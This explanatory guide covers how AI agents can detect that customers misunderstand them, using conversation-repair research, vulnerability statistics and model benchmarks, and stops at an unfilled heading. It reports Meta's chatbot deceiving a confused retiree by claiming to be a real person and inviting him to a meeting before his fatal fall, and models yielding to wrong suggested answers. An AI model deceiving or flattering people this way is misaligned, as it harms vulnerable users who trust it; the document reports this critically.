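# How AI agents should detect and respond to people who may not understand them

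## What does it mean that the other person may not understand?

An AI agent is an AI system that talks to people and takes or prepares actions for a person or business, called its principal. Businesses use agents to sell, answer customers and arrange appointments, and individuals use them to deal with businesses and strangers. The human the agent talks to is the counterparty, who may be a customer, a user or someone the agent has contacted unexpectedly. Comprehension means that the counterparty understands both the message and what follows from it for them, since a person can understand the message without understanding its consequences.

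For example, an AI agent might phone a household on behalf of an energy supplier (the principal) and offer a 12-month tariff, or price plan, with a £150 fee for leaving early. The woman who answers (the counterparty) says "yes, yes" but twice asks whether the call is about her meter. Those two questions are the only sign that she may not understand what she is being offered.

### Four things a person can miss

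She may not have heard or understood the words. "Tariff" and "exit fee" are trade terms, the line may be poor, and English may not be her first language.

She may also have heard every word without understanding that the plan commits her for a year and that she owes the £150 only if she leaves before the year ends.

She also has to understand how the offer would affect her, which depends on facts that aren't in it. If she is moving in with her daughter in the spring, she can expect to pay the exit fee. If she already has a cheaper tariff, she would lose money from the first day. She could explain the new tariff correctly to a neighbour and still not connect it with her own plans, and an agent that doesn't know those plans can't tell that she has missed the connection.

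She may also be wrong about who or what is speaking, and for whom. She may think the voice is a human being, or that it is calling from the company that reads the meters, or that it is looking for a good deal for her when it works for the seller.

Her questions about the meter most naturally suggest that she is mistaken about who is speaking. If she thinks somebody wants to arrange a meter visit, her "yes, yes" may mean that she agrees to the visit. But she may also understand the offer perfectly well and want a faulty meter dealt with first. She could have asked twice because she forgot the answer, did not follow it, or never got one. People say "yes, yes" when they agree, when they are being polite, and when they want to get off the phone. Acquiescence, which means saying yes or agreeing without having understood, looks the same in writing as a real yes.

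### When the mistake is about the speaker

A person can follow everything else in a conversation and still be wrong about who they are talking to. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters report, tells the story of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man who lived in New Jersey. He had suffered a stroke in 2017, and by early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion. His wife had booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

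Wongbandue had been exchanging messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta. Over an exchange of about a thousand words, he conveyed, in often garbled messages, that he had had a stroke and was confused. The chatbot began sending romantic messages, proposed a meeting, and gave him a street address in New York with a door code. On the evening of 25 March he set off for the train with a suitcase, fell near a university parking lot, and died three days later.

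He seems to have followed the words and the content. He answered the invitation, suggested that they meet before going any further, and asked where she lived. But he did not know that there was no woman. The case is uncomfortable because he suspected this and repeatedly asked whether she was real. The chatbot answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!"

Meta had labelled the chat with a line at the top stating that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" also appeared in small type under the persona's name, close to a blue check mark, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic. This second label was in front of him for the whole conversation but did not register, and the chatbot answered his question with a false statement about itself.

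Wongbandue's daughter thinks he would probably have given up the trip if the chatbot had not claimed to be real, which is plausible, though nobody can know. His wife and daughter tried and failed to talk him out of going, but they didn't know his friend in New York was a chatbot until they found the messages the next day. Meta declined to comment on the death. Its internal chatbot standards, which Horwitz had seen, did not restrict bots from claiming to be real people. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved those standards, according to a companion article reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

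Much of the public worry about chatbots concerns children. Robert Mahari of Stanford's CodeX centre, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), pointed out that this victim, Wongbandue, was an adult, and feared that policymakers would rely too heavily on age checks. An age check would not have kept Wongbandue from using the chatbot.

### Three causes, three remedies

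The reason a person has not understood matters as much as what they missed, because a remedy for one cause can be useless for another.

Anyone can be briefly confused. The woman on the phone may have been asleep, the television may be on, or she may have mistaken the agent for the meter company, whose call she had been waiting for all morning. The agent should start again by saying who is calling and why, then explain the offer in plainer terms. If this kind of confusion is the only problem, it clears up within the call.

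Limited proficiency means a command of the conversation's language too weak for the matter at hand. Someone who copes easily with a delivery driver may be lost in a contract. Another language or an interpreter helps, but the person does not necessarily need simpler ideas. The best evidence comes from the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills. In the 2022–23 round, some people could not take part in the full assessment because of a language barrier, so interviewers gave them a short questionnaire in any of 43 languages. According to the OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*, 91% of this group were foreign-born and 31% had at least a post-secondary qualification. In Estonia, Finland, Hungary, the Netherlands and the Flemish Region of Belgium, more than half had such a qualification. Many of these people could presumably weigh up a 12-month tariff as well as the supplier's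 own staff could, if the offer were in a language they know.

A cognitive limitation affects what a person can take in, remember or work through, whatever the language. It may be lasting, as with dementia, a learning disability or a brain injury, or temporary, as with a fever, a strong painkiller or too much alcohol. WHO's *Dementia* (2026) lists trouble following conversations and difficulty making decisions among the early signs, and a sales call requires the person to do both. It may help to give the person less information at a time, provide something in writing they can go back to, or have someone they trust with them. If the limitation is temporary, it may be best to call another day. With dementia, another day may be no better, and there will be some decisions the person can't make however they are explained.

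Mistaking one cause for another does harm. A flawless Polish translation does not help a Polish speaker who forgets the exit fee before the call ends. An engineer with weak English would be right to be offended if told that perhaps a relative should handle this. One person may also have several causes at once. Wongbandue came to the United States from Thailand speaking no English, and decades later he had a stroke. His garbled messages could reflect the stroke, a second language, clumsy typing or all three, and nobody could tell which from the text alone.

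Low literacy and numeracy don't fit neatly into this scheme. They last, but they are not usually a cognitive limitation, and they affect many people who are speaking their first language. In a phone call they will mostly look like passing confusion over a particular sum or term. Stating it more plainly may be enough to clear up that confusion, but the person will have trouble again with the next sum.

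### Comprehension, mental capacity and consent

Comprehension concerns one message, in this case whether the woman has understood the exit fee. Mental capacity is the ability to understand, retain and weigh information and to communicate a choice, and it applies to one decision at one time. Consent is the act of agreeing freely, knowing what one is agreeing to, and with the capacity to decide.

People with full capacity fail to understand things all the time, often because the explanation was bad. Failing to understand is therefore poor evidence that someone lacks capacity, which depends on whether she could understand a decent explanation. A rushed sales script doesn't test that. Capacity also varies with the decision and the time of day, so it can only be judged for a specific decision. Someone with moderate dementia may be able to decide that she would like a call back tomorrow but unable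 to compare two tariffs, or she may manage the comparison in the morning but not in the evening.

A person who understands an offer and is able to decide on it hasn't necessarily consented to it. The woman might understand every term and be fully able to choose, but say "yes, yes" only to mean "go on, I'm listening". The agent would then have no agreement to record, even though it had explained the tariff successfully.

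Doubt about a person's understanding does not by itself give anyone authority over that person. Wongbandue's son called the police on the evening his father left home. According to Wongbandue's wife, the officers told her they could not stop him from leaving. The most they could do was persuade him to carry a tracking device. If police officers in the house with his worried family could do so little, an agent on the telephone can do even less. It can withhold its own offer, but it cannot take over the other person's decisions.

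### How many people this concerns

No official statistic counts the people who would fail to follow a given call. Several count groups in which the risk is higher.

The broadest measure is of basic skills. Across the 31 countries and economies in the latest Survey of Adult Skills, the OECD found that 31% of adults scored at or below Level 1, the second-lowest of six bands, in literacy or numeracy. The share was 24% in England and 37% in the United States, and ranged from 13% in Japan to 61% in Chile. *Unequal Skills Unequal Lives* (Meierkord, 2025) put the figure for literacy alone at one in four. Adults at this level typically struggle to find a single stated fact in a short text, follow simple instructions or calculate with whole numbers. Those below Level 1 can at best understand short, simple sentences, according to *Survey of Adult Skills 2023* (OECD, 2024). An offer with a term, a price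 and a conditional fee is harder to understand than that. The literacy test measures reading, and people may follow speech better than print, or worse, since they cannot go back over it. The survey also stops at age 65, so it leaves out the ages at which dementia is most common.

About 74.2 million people in the United States, or 22.9% of those aged five and over, spoke a language other than English at home in 2025, according to USAFacts' *How many people speak a language other than English at home*. The Census Bureau earlier reported that 62% of such people also spoke English "very well". If that share still holds, roughly 28 million people speak English less than "very well" and are officially classed as limited English proficient. According to the notes to Migration Policy Institute's *Number and Share of Limited English Proficient (LEP) Persons, by State, 1990-2024*, this category is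 based on people's own rating of their spoken English and includes everyone who answered "well", "not well" or "not at all". Many of the 28 million would therefore have no difficulty with the energy call.

The most quoted British figure is larger still. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, estimated that 26.4 million adults had characteristics of vulnerability in May 2024, or 49% of all UK adults, down from 52% two years before, as Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025) reported. But the FCA defines vulnerable customers as people whose circumstances make harm especially likely if a business takes too little care, and many of those circumstances don't affect understanding. The slides of the FCA's *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025) list four drivers of vulnerability: poor health, negative life events, low resilience and low capability.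 A recently bereaved accountant with no savings could count under two of them and still fully understand a tariff. Low capability is the most relevant driver here, since it covers weak English, learning difficulties and poor numeracy, as well as digital exclusion. The same slides give a reason not to rely on people's own estimates of what they know, since only 54% of adults with poor financial numeracy rated their knowledge of financial matters as low.

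Dementia is rarer, but it affects comprehension more directly than anything else in these figures. WHO estimates that 57 million people worldwide had dementia in 2021, with nearly 10 million new cases a year. The UK has nearly one million people with dementia, according to Alzheimer's Society's *Unlocking the door to dementia diagnosis and treatments* (2026), and the charity expects 1.4 million by 2040. In the United States, the Alzheimer's Association estimates that 7.4 million people aged 65 and over have Alzheimer's dementia in 2026, about one in nine. The share rises from 5.2% at ages 65 to 74 to 35.8% at 85 and over. The estimate is extrapolated from a single Chicago study, though a national study found a similar rate, 10%, for all dementias in 2016. About another 20% of older Americans have mild cognitive impairment, a lesser decline that can precede dementia. An agent that phones households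 in the daytime will speak to many people in both groups.

Many people who may not understand an agent could not warn it even if it asked, because nobody has told them they have a condition. The Brain Charity reports that more than a third of people with dementia in the UK are thought to have no diagnosis. According to the Alzheimer's Association, only about half of Americans with a dementia diagnosis in their Medicare billing records report being told of it, and one recent study estimated that 8% of older Americans with mild cognitive impairment receive a diagnosis. A supplier that relies on customers to declare a condition, or on a flag in its own records, will miss most people with mild impairment and a large share of those with dementia.

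## How do people repair misunderstanding in conversation, and do AI systems do the same?

If neither the customer nor the supplier's records will warn an agent that she may not understand it, the agent has to find out from the conversation. People do this with each other all day, mostly without noticing. Researchers who study conversation divide the skill into grounding and repair. Grounding is how two speakers establish that each has understood the other well enough to go on. Repair is how speakers point out and fix trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding.

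### Saying something is only half of telling someone

An agent can read out the sentence about the exit fee without having explained the fee. Clark and Schaefer (1989) argued in *Contributing to Discourse* that saying something in conversation is not enough to communicate it. They studied a large collection of secretly taped British conversations. In one, a man asks "how much does Norman get off", meaning time off. The other man says "pardon", hears the question again, says "oh", and answers "only Friday and Monday". The first attempt did not count as asking the question, because the other man had not yet understood it.

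Clark and Schaefer split every contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker says something to the listener. In the acceptance phase, the listener gives evidence of having understood, and the speaker decides whether that evidence is good enough. The contribution is complete when both believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". This standard, called the grounding criterion, depends on what the two people believe, so they can meet it and both be wrong. If the woman on the phone and the agent both wrongly believe that she has understood, they will carry on with the conversation while she waits for someone to come and look at her meter.

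The evidence can take five forms, which Clark and Schaefer rank roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. Continued attention: the listener goes on listening and shows no sign of a problem.
2. A relevant next turn: the listener answers the question or takes whatever step comes next. (A turn is one person's stretch of talk before the other speaks.)
3. Acknowledgement: the listener nods or says "uh huh" or "yeah".
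4. Demonstration: the listener shows what they took the speaker to mean, for example by paraphrasing it.
5. Display: the listener repeats the speaker's words.

The ranking suits some purposes better than others. Repeating the exact words is the best evidence for a phone number, because only the exact words matter. For an exit fee, a paraphrase would show more, since someone can repeat "a hundred and fifty pounds" without knowing when she would owe it. It is also odd to rank "yeah" above a relevant answer, because a good answer shows part of what the listener understood, while "yeah" shows only that she thinks she understood or wants to seem as if she did.

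If every reply needed another reply to confirm that it was understood, no conversation would end. Clark and Schaefer propose that people avoid this by expecting each acceptance to need weaker evidence than the one before. In one of their examples, a speaker reads out a book number, "F six two". The listener repeats it, the speaker says "yes", and the listener says "thanks very much" and moves on.

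Clark and Schaefer also distinguish four states a listener can be in: not noticing that anyone spoke, noticing but not hearing the words, hearing the words but not understanding them, and understanding what the speaker meant. A woman who knows what the agent meant by "exit fee" is in the last of these states, even if she hasn't connected the fee with her plan to move in the spring. Grounding theory therefore covers only part of the comprehension an agent needs to consider.

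### Good enough for what, and at what cost?

How much evidence a speaker should want that the listener has understood depends on the purpose of the conversation. Clark and Brennan (1991) note in *Grounding in Communication* that callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back more than 70% of the time. People dictating an address, unlike people gossiping, break it into short instalments and wait for the listener to repeat each one.

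The two speakers may also want different amounts of evidence. Clark and Brennan imagine a father teaching his five-year-old son a game. The father keeps testing the boy's understanding long after the boy thinks he understands. An agent explaining a contract is in a similar position, because it knows what the customer could lose and she may not. But "current purposes" doesn't specify whose purposes count, so an agent whose only purpose is to close the sale needs only a "yes".

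According to the principle of least collaborative effort, which Clark and Brennan take from a 1986 paper by Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, speakers try to minimise the total work that they and their listeners do to get a point across. A speaker will often give a rough description and let the listener ask about it, because composing a perfect one would take longer. How well this works depends on the medium, since a check that takes no effort in one medium may be difficult or impossible in another.

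Clark and Brennan list eight features a medium can have. People using it may be able to share a place, see each other, hear each other, receive messages as they are produced, send messages at the same time, keep their turns in order, look back over messages, and revise a message before sending it. A phone call has four of these features, but the two people don't share a place, can't see each other, and can't review or revise messages. An agent explaining a fee by phone therefore can't see that a customer looks puzzled, and the customer can't go back over the explanation. People on the phone also have to use speech where they might otherwise nod. In an analysis that Clark and Schaefer report, people who had asked a question acknowledged the answer 36% of the time face to face and 50% of the time on the phone.

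In live text chat, the words stay on the screen, which helps someone who reads slowly or wants to look up a term. But tone of voice is lost, and the customer has to stop and type an "okay". The dialogue researcher Traum notes that how often people acknowledge each other varies widely with the medium, so an agent should probably read less into a missing "okay" in chat than on the phone. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* reports that users in public threads commonly start repairs but often don't complete them.

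### Who points out the trouble, and who fixes it

*The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977), the classic account of repair, used recordings of everyday talk to distinguish who signals a problem from who fixes it. Either person can do either. An agent that says "twenty, sorry, twelve months" has signalled and fixed its own mistake. If the customer asks "how long?" and the agent answers "twelve months", she has signalled the problem and the agent has fixed it. If she is searching for a word and the agent supplies "tariff", she has signalled a problem in her own sentence and the agent has fixed it. If the agent gets her name wrong and she corrects it, she has both signalled and fixed the agent's mistake.

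Speakers repair most trouble themselves, usually before they finish the turn. If they don't, they have another chance in the brief moment after it. The listener has the next chance, and the speaker has one more after the listener replies. Listeners rarely interrupt to point out a problem. They often wait a little past the end of the turn, which gives the speaker extra time to notice it.

When listeners do speak up, they mostly point to the problem and let the speaker fix it, even if they know the answer. Schegloff and colleagues give the example of a boy counting to ten in a game of tag who says "eleven" instead of "seven". One girl waits until he has finished and then questions the "eleven". He repeats the mistake. A second girl says "Eleven?", and he corrects himself without either girl having said "seven".

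So a confused customer may only pause, or repeat one word as a question, and she will expect the agent to clear up the misunderstanding.

All this assumes that the listener knows there is a problem, but sometimes only her reply reveals it. Clark and Schaefer describe a man who asks "who evaluates the property". The woman he is talking to answers that it would be the surveyor for the building society. He says "no, I meant who decides what price it'll go on the market", and she answers the question he had in mind. She could not have asked him to clarify, because she thought she had understood. Only he could tell that she had answered a different question. Conversation analysts call this third-turn repair because the speaker's correction comes in the third turn, after his first remark and the listener's reply. It matters a great deal for agents because it works even when the other person doesn't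 know she has misunderstood.

### Three ways of asking, in twelve languages

Schegloff and colleagues studied English. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) studied how listeners ask for repair in 12 languages from eight language families, including Mandarin, Russian, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. They filmed informal conversations among families and friends, and in 48.5 hours of footage they found 2,053 cases in which a listener signalled trouble, about one every 1.4 minutes. After one request, the next came within about four minutes in 95% of cases.

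Three formats, alone or in combination, turned up in every language:

- An open request, such as "Huh?", signals a problem without showing where it is.
- A restricted request, such as "Who?", picks out the part that caused the trouble.
- A restricted offer, such as "She had a boy?", puts forward a guess for the speaker to confirm.

People tended to use the most specific format they could. Open requests were more likely when there was noise, when people talked over each other, or when the listener was busy with something else. In the researchers' model, the chance of an open request was 39% in ordinary conditions and 78% with noise. After an open request had failed, the chance of another fell to about 17%, because people usually moved on to something more precise. A customer who says "sorry?" three times in a row is therefore doing something unusual, and saying the same sentence a fourth time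 is unlikely to help her.

Repair is also quick. On average, the request and the fix together took no longer than the utterance they were fixing, so an agent that clears up small misunderstandings shouldn't ruin the flow of a call.

An agent should not expect a request for repair every 1.4 minutes, though. That figure comes from people who know each other well, and it counts only the trouble that listeners chose to signal. Someone on the phone to a company may be too polite, embarrassed or hurried to ask, and may make less effort with a machine. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) cites earlier work by Corti and Gillespie in which people were less likely to repair misunderstandings when they believed their partner was an AI. If that holds for customers, an agent that introduces itself as an AI will hear fewer requests for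 repair than a human caller would, and will have to do more to detect misunderstandings itself.

### The energy call, turn by turn

Suppose the agent says, "I can offer you our fixed tariff for twelve months, with a £150 exit fee," and the woman answers, "Yes, yes. Is this about my meter?"

The agent has offered her a tariff. Her "yes, yes" acknowledges the offer but is poor evidence that she understands or agrees. Her question is better evidence. It is a restricted offer, a type of repair request in which she guesses what the call is for and wants the agent to confirm or correct the guess. An agent that takes the question for a change of subject might reply, "I can't help with meters, but shall I set up the tariff?", which leaves her guess about the call uncorrected.

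A better reply corrects the guess first: "No, this isn't about your meter. I'm an automated assistant calling for an energy supplier, to offer you a different price plan." If she then says, "Oh, so nobody's coming round?", she shows she is letting go of that guess. The agent can confirm that nobody is coming and start explaining the price plan, one piece at a time.

Suppose she never mentions the meter. The agent asks, "Shall we start this week?" and she says, "Thursday, I'm in all day." Her answer fits the question, and an agent filling in a form could enter Thursday as the start date. But she doesn't need to be home for a new price to start, and "I'm in all day" makes sense only if she expects a visitor. She doesn't realize anything has gone wrong, so she has no reason to ask. The agent has to make the third-turn repair itself by saying, "Sorry, I wasn't clear. Nobody will be visiting.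 I meant the day your new prices would start." Then it has to explain the offer again, because what she agreed to before wasn't a tariff.

### Two different failures

An agent can fail in this call in two ways. It can fail to understand the woman, for instance by guessing which of two accounts she means by "the old one" when it could ask her. It can also fail to notice that she has not understood the agent. To correct that, it has to spot the problem in what she says and go back over its own words. An agent could be excellent at asking customers what they mean and still sign her up when she thinks she is booking a meter visit.

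Research on language models, the AI systems that generate what most agents say, is mainly about the first failure. For *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2024), Shaikh, Gligoric and colleagues had models produce turns in several sets of recorded dialogues, then counted grounding acts such as asking for clarification or acknowledging what the other person had said. The models produced fewer of these acts than humans did and tended to write as if common ground existed. The count measures how often models perform visible grounding acts, but not whether they detect that a listener is lost.

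### How often models ask

A follow-up paper, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), analysed real conversations between people and chatbots from two collections, WildChat and Bing Chat. It compared them with MultiWOZ, a set of dialogues in which one human plays the assistant. A language model labelled each turn, and the researchers checked its labels against their own on a small sample.

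The main result is that models started clarification a third as often as humans and made follow-up requests a sixteenth as often, where the humans are the chatbots' own users. Users clarified in 6% of their turns and models in 2%. But the human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of their turns, so models clarified about as often as people doing a similar job. The gap in follow-up requests is still large when compared with MultiWOZ, where users made only 1.7 times as many as their human assistants, while chatbot users made about 16 times as many as the models.

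People corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with chatbots, compared with 3% with a human assistant, though differences in the tasks may explain some of the gap. Users were also more likely to address a failure of understanding if they had just addressed one. In WildChat, 12% of users' opening turns did so, and when one turn did, the chance that the next would too was 30%. The models also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for humans playing the assistant. Overlong answers are a nuisance to most users, but they can make someone with weak English or a poor memory lose track of the conversation.

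The researchers used the same data to build RIFTS, a benchmark (standard test) of 1,740 real opening messages. Some messages are clear enough to answer straight away, but others need a clarifying question first. For example, "I need to remove a heart" could come from a surgeon or from someone editing a picture. The tested models, which included GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, scored 23% on average, below the 33% expected from random choice. They were right 96% of the time when they should have answered directly, but only 2% of the time when they should have asked a question.

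The answer key may contain errors, because another model predicted which messages would lead to trouble and its predictions were only moderately better than chance. The researchers kept only the cases where it was right and most confident, and 2% is too low to be explained by errors in the key. RIFTS measures whether a model asks for clarification when a request is unclear to it, and includes no cases where a person misunderstands the model.

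### When humans act and models ask

AI systems differ from people in more than how seldom they ask for clarification. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) used dialogues from the video game Minecraft in which one player can see a target structure and tells another how to build it. The researchers gave models the builder's role at points where the instructions were ambiguous, and compared the models' replies with what the human builders had done.

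The humans almost never asked about an ambiguous phrase. In one dialogue, a human builder was told to place blocks on each side of "the previous one", which could mean two things. The builder picked one, learned that it was wrong, moved the blocks and said "like that?" A model given the same instruction asked which of the two was meant. Across the ambiguous references to objects in the scene, humans asked about none and the best model, Llama 3.3, asked about five. The models had been told that they must ask if an instruction might be unclear, so these results don't show whether they would ask unprompted.

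The models' replies never showed the humans' habit of acting first and checking afterwards. That habit makes sense with blocks, which take seconds to move, but would be reckless with a contract that costs £150 to leave. An agent can wait longer before checking when its actions are easier to undo. Here too, only the builder's understanding is in question.

### When the user objects

Repair involves both asking questions and responding to the other person's doubts. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, tested both with 2,511 solvable and 2,600 unsolvable school-style maths problems. In one unsolvable problem, a girl places minus six crayons in each of 16 rows. Claude Sonnet 4.5 multiplied the numbers and answered minus 96.

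After each answer, the researchers sent one of three scripted challenges: "Are you sure?", the same question with the model's answer quoted back, or "Shouldn't it be 36?", which was always wrong. The table shows how often each model recognised an impossible problem at first, and how it responded when challenged. The ranges cover the three challenges.

| Model | Impossible problems recognised at first | Correct answers kept (solvable problems) | Wrong answers put right (impossible problems) |
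|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% | 99% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 98% | 13–46% |
| Phi-4 | 45% | 97–100% | about 5–10% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 63–92% | about 20–30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 18% | 57–69% | 45–52% |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 mostly kept their answers, whether right or wrong. DeepSeek's model corrected many mistakes but also abandoned many correct answers. Claude kept nearly all its correct answers on solvable problems, but when the researchers suggested 36 as the answer to the impossible ones, it often adopted that number, and the share of its mistakes that it corrected fell to 13%. Many wrong answers mentioned that the problem looked odd, from 42% for Phi-4 to 70% for Claude, though these figures come from an automatic classifier that was right about three-quarters of the time.

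A customer who says "Shouldn't it be £50?" could therefore get a firm and correct "no" from one agent and a false "yes" from another, and she can't tell which kind she is talking to. The tests measure whether a model detects a flaw in a question and whether it will reconsider its own answer, and they use scripted challenges, so they can't show what a model does when someone asks "Are you sure?" because they are lost.

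### Why training may discourage questions

The leading explanation is how developers train models to be helpful. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers tune it on examples of instructions and good responses, then on preference data, which records which of two replies people liked better. Shaikh and colleagues (2024) found that training on current preference data made models use fewer grounding acts. This is probably because people judge one reply at a time, and a full answer looks more useful than a question, even when the question would have prevented rounds of correction. Lachenmaier and colleagues also suggest that this kind of training may make models answer when they should hold back, but they did not test this.

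It can't be the full explanation. Shaikh and colleagues (2025) point out that models lean towards following instructions even before anyone trains them to, probably because of the text they learn from.

Whatever the cause, models' failure to ask clarifying questions looks more like a habit than an inability. When the RIFTS researchers used a forecast of trouble in the conversation to decide when to tell a small Llama model to ask a question, its score rose to 54%, well above every larger model they tested. Part of that gain may come from the method, since a similar forecaster had helped to choose the test messages. A business that deploys an agent can already instruct it to ask a question when trouble seems likely. More questions are not always better, though. Lachenmaier and colleagues cite research in which models asked generic questions that missed the actual problem, and asked them increasingly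 often as the conversation went on. People, by contrast, usually give up after one or two attempts to clarify.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to the models of late 2026, because the newest model in these studies is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and most of the others are older. The results also show no clear trend to extrapolate from. In Minecraft, models that reason step by step before replying asked more questions than an older model that did not, but on RIFTS the reasoning model o3-mini did no better than GPT-4o.

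### When one speaker has a weak command of the language

The most relevant data on the second failure, not noticing that the other person is lost, come from conversations between humans. *GrounDialog* (Zhang, Divekar and colleagues, 2023) paired fluent English speakers with people who rated their own English between beginner and upper intermediate. The fluent speaker played a hiring manager, and the other person had to find out the details of a job interview. The manager typed and a computer read the words aloud, so the interviewee could not be sure whether they were talking to a person or a chatbot. The researchers also planted contradictions between the two people's notes, such as a 30-minute interview in one and a 45-minute interview in the other.

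The 42 dialogues contain 1,569 turns, about 40% of which involved repair or grounding. The planted contradictions raised that figure, so it isn't a natural rate. The interviewees relied on asking for clarification, while about 30% of the managers' repair and grounding moves were proactive. In these moves, the managers raised things the interviewee hadn't asked about, such as whether the interviewee knew how to get to the company. None of the model studies above tested for this kind of initiative, which doesn't depend on the confused person speaking up.

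Even fluent humans did not always check understanding well. Zhang and colleagues illustrate such a check with an exchange in which a manager states the day and time of an interview and asks, "Will you be able to come?" The interviewee says "Yes, ma'am", and the annotation marks the matter as settled, though someone who had not caught the day could have given the same answer.

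## What signs can an agent go by, and how often do they mislead?

A person who says "Yes, ma'am" may still be lost, so an agent has to look for other signs. It can consider what people disclose about themselves, what they say, how they say it, and the context of the call. All four can mislead, because some people who are lost give no sign of it and some who understand seem confused.

### What people disclose

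The easiest sign to use is a customer's own statement, such as "I've had a stroke, so please go slowly." But the FCA's *Vulnerable customers encouraged to open up to firms* (2025) reports that only 42% of vulnerable customers said they had told a financial firm about their circumstances. Reasons for keeping quiet included embarrassment (37%), not wanting different treatment (24%), fear of a worse deal (23%) and not knowing that the firm would help (19%). Critical Research's *Vulnerability review* (2024) describes the survey behind these figures, which covered 1,500 UK adults in spring 2024. An agent can address the last two reasons by saying what help it can give and that asking for it won't change the price.

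That survey covers every kind of vulnerability, so the rate for people who have trouble understanding could be higher or lower. Fitch, Evans and colleagues (2017) give a closer figure in *Vulnerability*, a guide for British lenders. They surveyed 1,524 frontline staff who take credit applications. Staff reported that at least a third of the customers with decision-making difficulties had not volunteered the fact. Staff can only count customers whose difficulties they noticed, so the true share is presumably larger.

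Some lenders begin every application by asking whether the customer needs any support, which staff call "the mental capacity question". Fitch and colleagues welcome the question but warn that customers may not know they have a limitation, or may fear being refused if they admit to one. The woman who thinks the energy supplier is calling about her meter would honestly answer that she needs no help.

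### What people say

The FCA's *CONC 2.10 Mental capacity guidance*, part of its rulebook for consumer credit, gives lenders nine examples of signs that a customer's mental capacity may be limited:

1. An existing customer makes a decision that seems unexpected or out of character.
2. A relative, close friend, carer or clinician raises a concern.
3. The lender has reason to believe that a diagnosed impairment left the customer without capacity for similar decisions in the past.
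4. The customer does not understand what they are applying for.
5. The customer cannot understand the lender's explanations, especially of the main risks.
6. The customer cannot retain those explanations.
7. The customer cannot weigh them up.
8. The customer cannot communicate a decision by any reasonable means.
9. The customer is confused about personal details such as a date of birth or address.

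The guidance is about lending decisions, so it doesn't cover the energy call, but the signs it lists are relevant to any sale. Lenders should assume that a customer has capacity unless they know or reasonably suspect otherwise, and even a known condition such as dementia does not by itself show that the customer lacks capacity.

The first three signs depend on past dealings with the customer or on someone else speaking up, and an agent phoning a stranger usually has neither. The next four are closer to conclusions than to signs, because an agent that already knew the customer didn't understand what she was applying for would have little need for the list.

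Fitch and colleagues turned the FCA's list into signs that staff can listen for on calls. Their BRUCE protocol is a reminder to monitor a customer's **b**ehaviour and talk for trouble with **r**emembering, **u**nderstanding, **c**ommunicating and **e**valuating (weighing up). The table gives some of the signs, each with an innocent explanation.

| Part of BRUCE | What to listen for | What else it could mean |
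|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and talk | Evident confusion, fading concentration | Someone else in the room is talking to her |
| Remembering | The same question again, conflicting answers, a lost thread | The first answer was unclear or never came |
| Understanding | Answers that don't fit the question, distress | The agent misheard her |
| Communicating | Only "yes" or "no", or an echo of the last thing said | She is in a hurry |
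| Evaluating | Difficulty choosing between options | She is indecisive, or the options are much alike |

The energy call contains several of these signs: the repeated question about the meter, the "yes, yes" and the "Thursday, I'm in all day." An agent that counted signs might conclude that the woman had trouble remembering, communicating and understanding, even though her one mistake about the purpose of the call explains all the signs.

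Staff find this hard too. In the lenders' survey, 71% said they routinely looked for signs of limited capacity, but only 9% said such customers were easy to identify. In a typical month, a staff member dealt with a median of 238 customers and noticed four with serious trouble understanding, three with trouble communicating, two with trouble remembering and two with trouble weighing things up.

Customers' own accounts differ from those of staff. Fitch and colleagues cite a survey in which about 3,000 people with mental health problems described applying for a loan. About a quarter (24%) said they had been unable to understand the terms, 38% couldn't remember what they had been told, and 48% couldn't weigh up the advantages and disadvantages. Staff seldom noticed trouble with weighing up, the problem customers reported most often, although the two surveys cover different people. Someone who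 can't compare two tariffs may still sound fluent and confident.

### Can language models catch it?

So far, language models are poor at noticing when a customer contradicts herself, even though they have the whole transcript. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) describes a test of 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on Chinese and English dialogues. In some dialogues, the user's latest message conflicted with the earlier conversation, but the user didn't point this out. The models recognised an average of 20% of these conflicts when replying to the user. When the researchers asked them to classify each message, the average rose to 25%, and the best model recognised 53%. The most common error was mistaking a conflict for normal conversation.

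Models also undercount misunderstandings. *Corpus of Cross-lingual Dialogues with Minutes and Detection of Misunderstandings* (2025) tested whether Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, could find them in transcripts of cross-lingual conversations. It usually reported one in a long stretch where human annotators had found several. That might be enough to flag a call for review, but an agent that has to repair each misunderstanding as it happens would miss most of them.

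Repeated questions are easier to count. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses repeated prompts and requests for clarification as signs of difficulty in real conversations with AI. It separates people who are struggling with the subject from those struggling with the AI's last reply ("I don't get your answer"). An agent could make the same distinction, explaining the tariff to the first group and rephrasing its last reply for the second.

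### How people say it

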